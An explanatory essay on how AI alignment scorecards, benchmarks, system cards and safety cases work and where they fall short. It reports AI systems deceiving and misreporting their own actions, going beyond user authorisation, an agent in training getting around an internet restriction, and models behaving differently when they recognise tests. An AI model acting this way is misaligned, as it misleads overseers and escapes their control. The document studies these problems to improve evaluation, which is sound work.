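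The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts read evidence about nine companies and gave letter grades in the domains they knew. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

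Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Anthropic's grades ranged from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. OpenAI's lowest grade was also a D+ in that domain. If the index used each company's lowest grade instead of its average, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie.

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results for models. Most of the others concern the company's conduct, such as whether it protects whistleblowers or lets outsiders test a model before release. Alibaba Cloud did better on the benchmarks than the institute expected but received a D− overall, partly because it had published no safety framework. That grade might be very useful to a government deciding how closely to supervise the company, but it would be little help in choosing between two models.

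The criteria also include policy positions, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Experts set the weights themselves, so they can use what they know about each case. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed or recalculate the result with other weights.

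### Reporting a profile

Designers can also report the scores separately. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, generally present alignment results this way, with findings for each behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with misuse. With separate scores, a reader would see A's 30 for harmlessness and could decide how much it matters for a particular use.

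A profile avoids the problems of weighting and aggregation, but the developer still chooses the behaviours, test items and judge used to evaluate its own model. Developers may also divide up behaviour differently, which makes their system cards hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute relies partly on such documents and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

For designers who want a single score, the OECD handbook recommends repeating the calculation with different indicators, scales, weights and rules, and reporting how much the ranking changes. Tong and colleagues did part of this when they had a second judge mark the smaller model's answers. STAGE stayed in first place, but changing the judge could not show how much its lead depended on the two over-refusal tests. The handbook gives an example that ranks 23 countries by technological achievement using five weighting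 methods. Finland was first or joint first every time, while Norway ranked anywhere from 5th to 16th.

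## Can a scorecard show that a system is aligned?

A ranking that stays the same however the scores are weighted can still mislead if the tests miss the behaviour that matters. On this evidence, scorecards can show that a system has a particular fault and can support claims about how it behaves under the conditions tested, but they cannot establish that it will behave well wherever people use it.

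### Catching known faults

Scorecards let developers compare models, see where one quality has improved at the expense of another, and check whether an old fault has returned. In September 2026, OpenAI acted on such results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking first.

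Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permissions. Averaging the two criteria could have hidden this trade-off.

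OpenAI's decision shows that alignment tests can catch a fault before release and that a company may act on the result. It is weaker evidence of how many faults such tests miss. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided how to respond, and another company might have released the same model.

Scorecards are especially useful for comparing versions, because the test stays the same and only the model changes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer models violated constraints less often in five families and more often in four, so a newer version can't be assumed to be safer. The violation rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and neither increase is likely to be due to chance.

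### The model is only part of the system

Most scorecards test a model, but people use a product that somebody has built around it. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, expressed the difference as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the system in use, M is the model, and S is the surrounding software, including instructions, memory and tools. C is the context (the users, the task and the people who oversee it). In the paper's example, two medical advice systems use the same model. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish the two systems, because M is identical.

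Vishwarupe and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about alignment to state which level their evidence comes from. They distinguish four levels: the model and its training, its responses to fixed questions, its behaviour in a conversation, and the behaviour of a whole system in an organisation. Benchmarks mostly test responses to fixed questions, but people often use the results to make claims about whole systems.

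To see what benchmarks leave out, two trained coders rated 16 of them on eight properties. They gave 2 if a benchmark explicitly measured the property, 1 if it did so partly or incidentally, and 0 if it did not. The ratings add up as follows:

| Property | Benchmarks rated 2 | Benchmarks rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying vague requests | 1 | 5 |
| Letting the user steer the process | 0 | 1 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
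| Remembering earlier parts of a conversation | 4 | 3 |
| Building shared understanding | 2 | 4 |
| Sharing the work of correcting mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | 1 | 10 |

Drawing on real conversations did not guarantee better coverage. Chatbot Arena, where people talk to two models and vote for one, partly covered four properties, but Arena-Hard, which takes its questions from Chatbot Arena, partly covered one.

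The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings and settled seven of the eight disagreements by choosing the lower rating. One of those seven was over whether HELM, a broad collection of tests, helps users check answers, so the result that none of the 16 benchmarks does this depends on a strict reading. The 16 also include MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which test knowledge and reasoning and were unlikely to cover such properties. Still, a less strict reading would hardly change the finding that benchmarks neglect whether users can check or steer what a model does.

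The researchers then tested whether the surrounding software makes a difference. Three models each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The first set made the model a plain chatbot. The other three told it either to ask for missing details, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. For example, someone who takes the blood-pressure drug lisinopril might ask whether a potassium supplement is safe. A model told to help the user check the answer would state its confidence and assumptions and suggest a blood test.

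Two coders who did not know which instructions a model had received rated the transcripts from 0 to 2. These are the average ratings for helping the user check, on the 12 questions that left out important details:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask for details | Propose a plan | Help to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
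| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the models were tested as plain chatbots, Llama did best and Claude was well behind. With instructions to help the user check, Claude received the top rating on all 12 questions, while GPT-4o's average did not change. The differences between Llama's four averages may be due to chance. The prompt also affected the results of Jo's car-wash experiments, where instructions that worked in a short prompt mostly failed in a long one.

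This is good evidence that the same software can affect models differently, but the experiment was small. It varied only the instructions, not memory or tools, and involved no real users. GPT-4o was also about two years old.

A common reply is that tests of models are cheap, repeatable and comparable between companies, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparison matters and propose testing all models with the same few sets of instructions. Another reply is that companies already monitor their products in use. The researchers answer that clicks and return visits measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its output.

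They go too far when they write that evidence from one level provides an upper bound for the levels above. In their own experiment, Claude's rating rose from 0.42 to 2.00 with suitable instructions, so software can make a system better than a test of the plain model suggests. Their argument limits what we can conclude from a model's score, but the score is still evidence. A scorecard that tests the finished product in realistic conditions avoids much of the problem.

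### Safety or general ability?

A model may score well on an alignment test mainly because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this overlap for 26 chat models. They took the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, including Physical IQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used it as a capability score. They then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark:

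| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging what is wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave less safely. The ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like two more ability tests. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in general ability as progress on safety.

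The results fit the distinction between knowing what people want and being inclined to do it. ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test examine what models do. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation.

A score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer credits the gain to safety research, or expects the score to show whether a capable model has bad aims.

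Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later found a less uniform pattern in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16, so the strength of the correlation depended on which accuracy measure was used.

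R-Judge's official metric has a more basic fault. It is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. This is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

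Lack of skill can also look like safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it came last at recognising safe records in R-Judge and second from last at resisting instructions that an attacker had planted in its data.

Some safety scores appear to measure something besides knowledge. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for two knowledge tests, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about that behaviour rather than about safety in general. Correlations can also change with the choice of models. An early comparison of seven models suggested that models that did well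 on AgentHarm did badly at recognising safe records (−0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models (0.02).

### When a model recognises the test

A test result is a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can recognize tests and behaves differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. This means that, given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

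These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted. Some of the clues may have had little to do with testing. The identity of the model that produced a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and Li and colleagues adjusted the scores to reduce this effect.

Evidence that models recognise tests unprompted comes mainly from developers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined its models' internal representations and found signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in an evaluation.

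Anthropic's 2026 system cards report similar behaviour in other models. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words, so an evaluator who only reads a model's reasoning will miss some cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness in that model. According to the post, this means some of the card's conclusions are too confident, but it does not show that the model is unsafe.

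A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a scorecard only if it changes the model's behaviour. The clearest evidence that it does comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained models not to act covertly, and covert behaviour became less common in tests. But the training also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

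*The Evaluation Differential* defines the difference between the two settings as:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, P_D is how often it occurs under conditions like those of ordinary use, and ED is P_T minus P_D. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is no higher than 10%. If the model acts covertly less often when it recognises a test, and ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. The test would seem to confirm the developer's claim even though the claim is false.

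An average score can hide a difference between how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use, even over many trials. Suppose half of an evaluator's trials look like tests and half look like ordinary use. A model that behaves well in every test-like trial and in none of the others scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well in half of each kind. The evaluator has to compare results from the two kinds of trial to tell these models apart.

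Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes several kinds of test awareness and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind they measure.

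Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, or check whether a model's behaviour changes when they suppress its internal signs of detecting a test. If the results hardly change, the model is less likely to behave very differently outside the tests. But evaluators still have to assume that the model doesn't detect the realistic version as a test, and that assumption gets harder to justify as models get better at detecting tests.

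### Training towards the measured criteria

Developers can raise a score by training a model for the test, and the score may then improve more than the behaviour it stands for. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, warns that fixed metrics invite this kind of gaming and that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

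A score can be inflated even if nobody trains on the test questions. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which behaves well in 90% of situations like those in the test. The developer tries each version on 100 independent items and keeps the best. Luck alone will move a typical score by about three points, so the winner will probably score around 95%. It should score only about 90% on new items.

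Training a model to meet a criterion can make it more aligned. Learner drivers practise the manoeuvres in the driving test, which makes them better drivers because the test resembles driving. Similarly, if developers train a model to ask before deleting files and it then also asks in new situations, they have made it more aligned in that respect. To find out whether it does, they need to test it in situations they didn't use to train it or to choose between versions.

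### What a thousand passes show

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test, and others are of a kind that nobody thought to include. Suppose a system goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^1000

To find the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

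A system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. At any higher rate, it would complete all 1,000 without a failure less than 5% of the time. At one million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

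The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If they are 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and a model that passes a scenario once nearly always passes it again, the evidence is closer to 50 trials than 1,000, and the limit rises to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, so results from a thousand requests to tidy a laptop can't be used to set a limit on how often an assistant will misuse a bank account.

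Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks suggests that existing tests cover mainly familiar dangers. About 81% test only risks that their designers had already defined, and two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

Even for known risks, a failure rate in a test doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use, because some requests are much more common than others. To estimate the rate in use, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But sexual requests made up 5.93% of a sample of real conversations, and self-harm requests only 0.05%. By their formula, the expected rates in use are about 0.001% for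 self-harm and 0.9% for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The table in their paper gives 0.12% for sexual content, which does not match the formula.) The calculation ignores how serious each harm is, so a harm with a lower rate can still matter more.

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass because a single failure disproves the claim that a system never does something, which no number of passes can prove. The imbalance is greater when a misaligned system can recognise tests. Suppose an aligned system passes a test 99% of the time and a misaligned one, which usually recognises the test, passes 90% of the time. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a system is aligned should move to only about 52% after a pass, but to about 9% after a failure. Repeating the test helps little if the misaligned system recognises it every time.

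*The Evaluation Differential* similarly distinguishes between kinds of claim. If a model behaves differently in use than in testing, the claim that it can do something under the observed conditions remains true. A claim about how often it does so becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false. Failures still need checking, because the judge may have made a mistake or the model may have treated the scenario as fiction.

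### Profiles, outsiders, deployment and safety cases

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues want researchers to report an alignment profile instead of a single score. Their template has six entries: the level of the claim, the evidence about the model, the evidence from conversations, the surrounding software, the context of use, and the systems the claim applies to. "Not measured" is an acceptable answer. For the laptop assistant, the developer might report testing it on simulated office files, with a confirmation step switched on, and never on family photographs. Filling in the profile takes little effort and discourages exaggerated claims, but it adds no new evidence. A developer could also skip a test that might embarrass it and truthfully write "not measured".

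Outside evaluators can supply evidence that a developer did not choose. For example, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a bad result, and they can use judges from a different model family. But they depend on the developer for access, and a model may recognise their tests as easily as the developer's own.

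Evidence from deployment doesn't depend on imitating real use, and it can reveal failures that nobody had listed. Its main weakness is that the harm may already have happened. Monitoring helps only if people respond quickly. Mint describes an incident in September 2026 in which an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. Monitors can also miss failures, especially if a system gives a false account of what it did. Releasing a system to a small group first limits the damage, but rare failures may then take longer to appear.

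A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that the laptop assistant will not permanently destroy files its owner wants. The developer might argue that the assistant can only move files to a recovery folder, that it has no permission to empty that folder, and that the owner receives a list of the files a week before the folder is emptied. Engineers can check the first two claims by inspecting and attacking the software, even if the assistant recognises every alignment test. A trial with real owners could show whether they read the list.

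A safety case comes closest of the four remedies to answering the question a scorecard leaves open, because it has to connect the test results to the intended use. It can also rely on limits that hold even if the assistant's disposition is bad. Relying on such limits works much better for a laptop assistant with few permissions than for an agent that needs broad access to do its job. The argument for that agent may have to rest on its disposition, and therefore on the same tests. A safety case can also be incomplete. If photographs stored online bypass the recovery folder, the argument fails for those photographs, however well the assistant scored.
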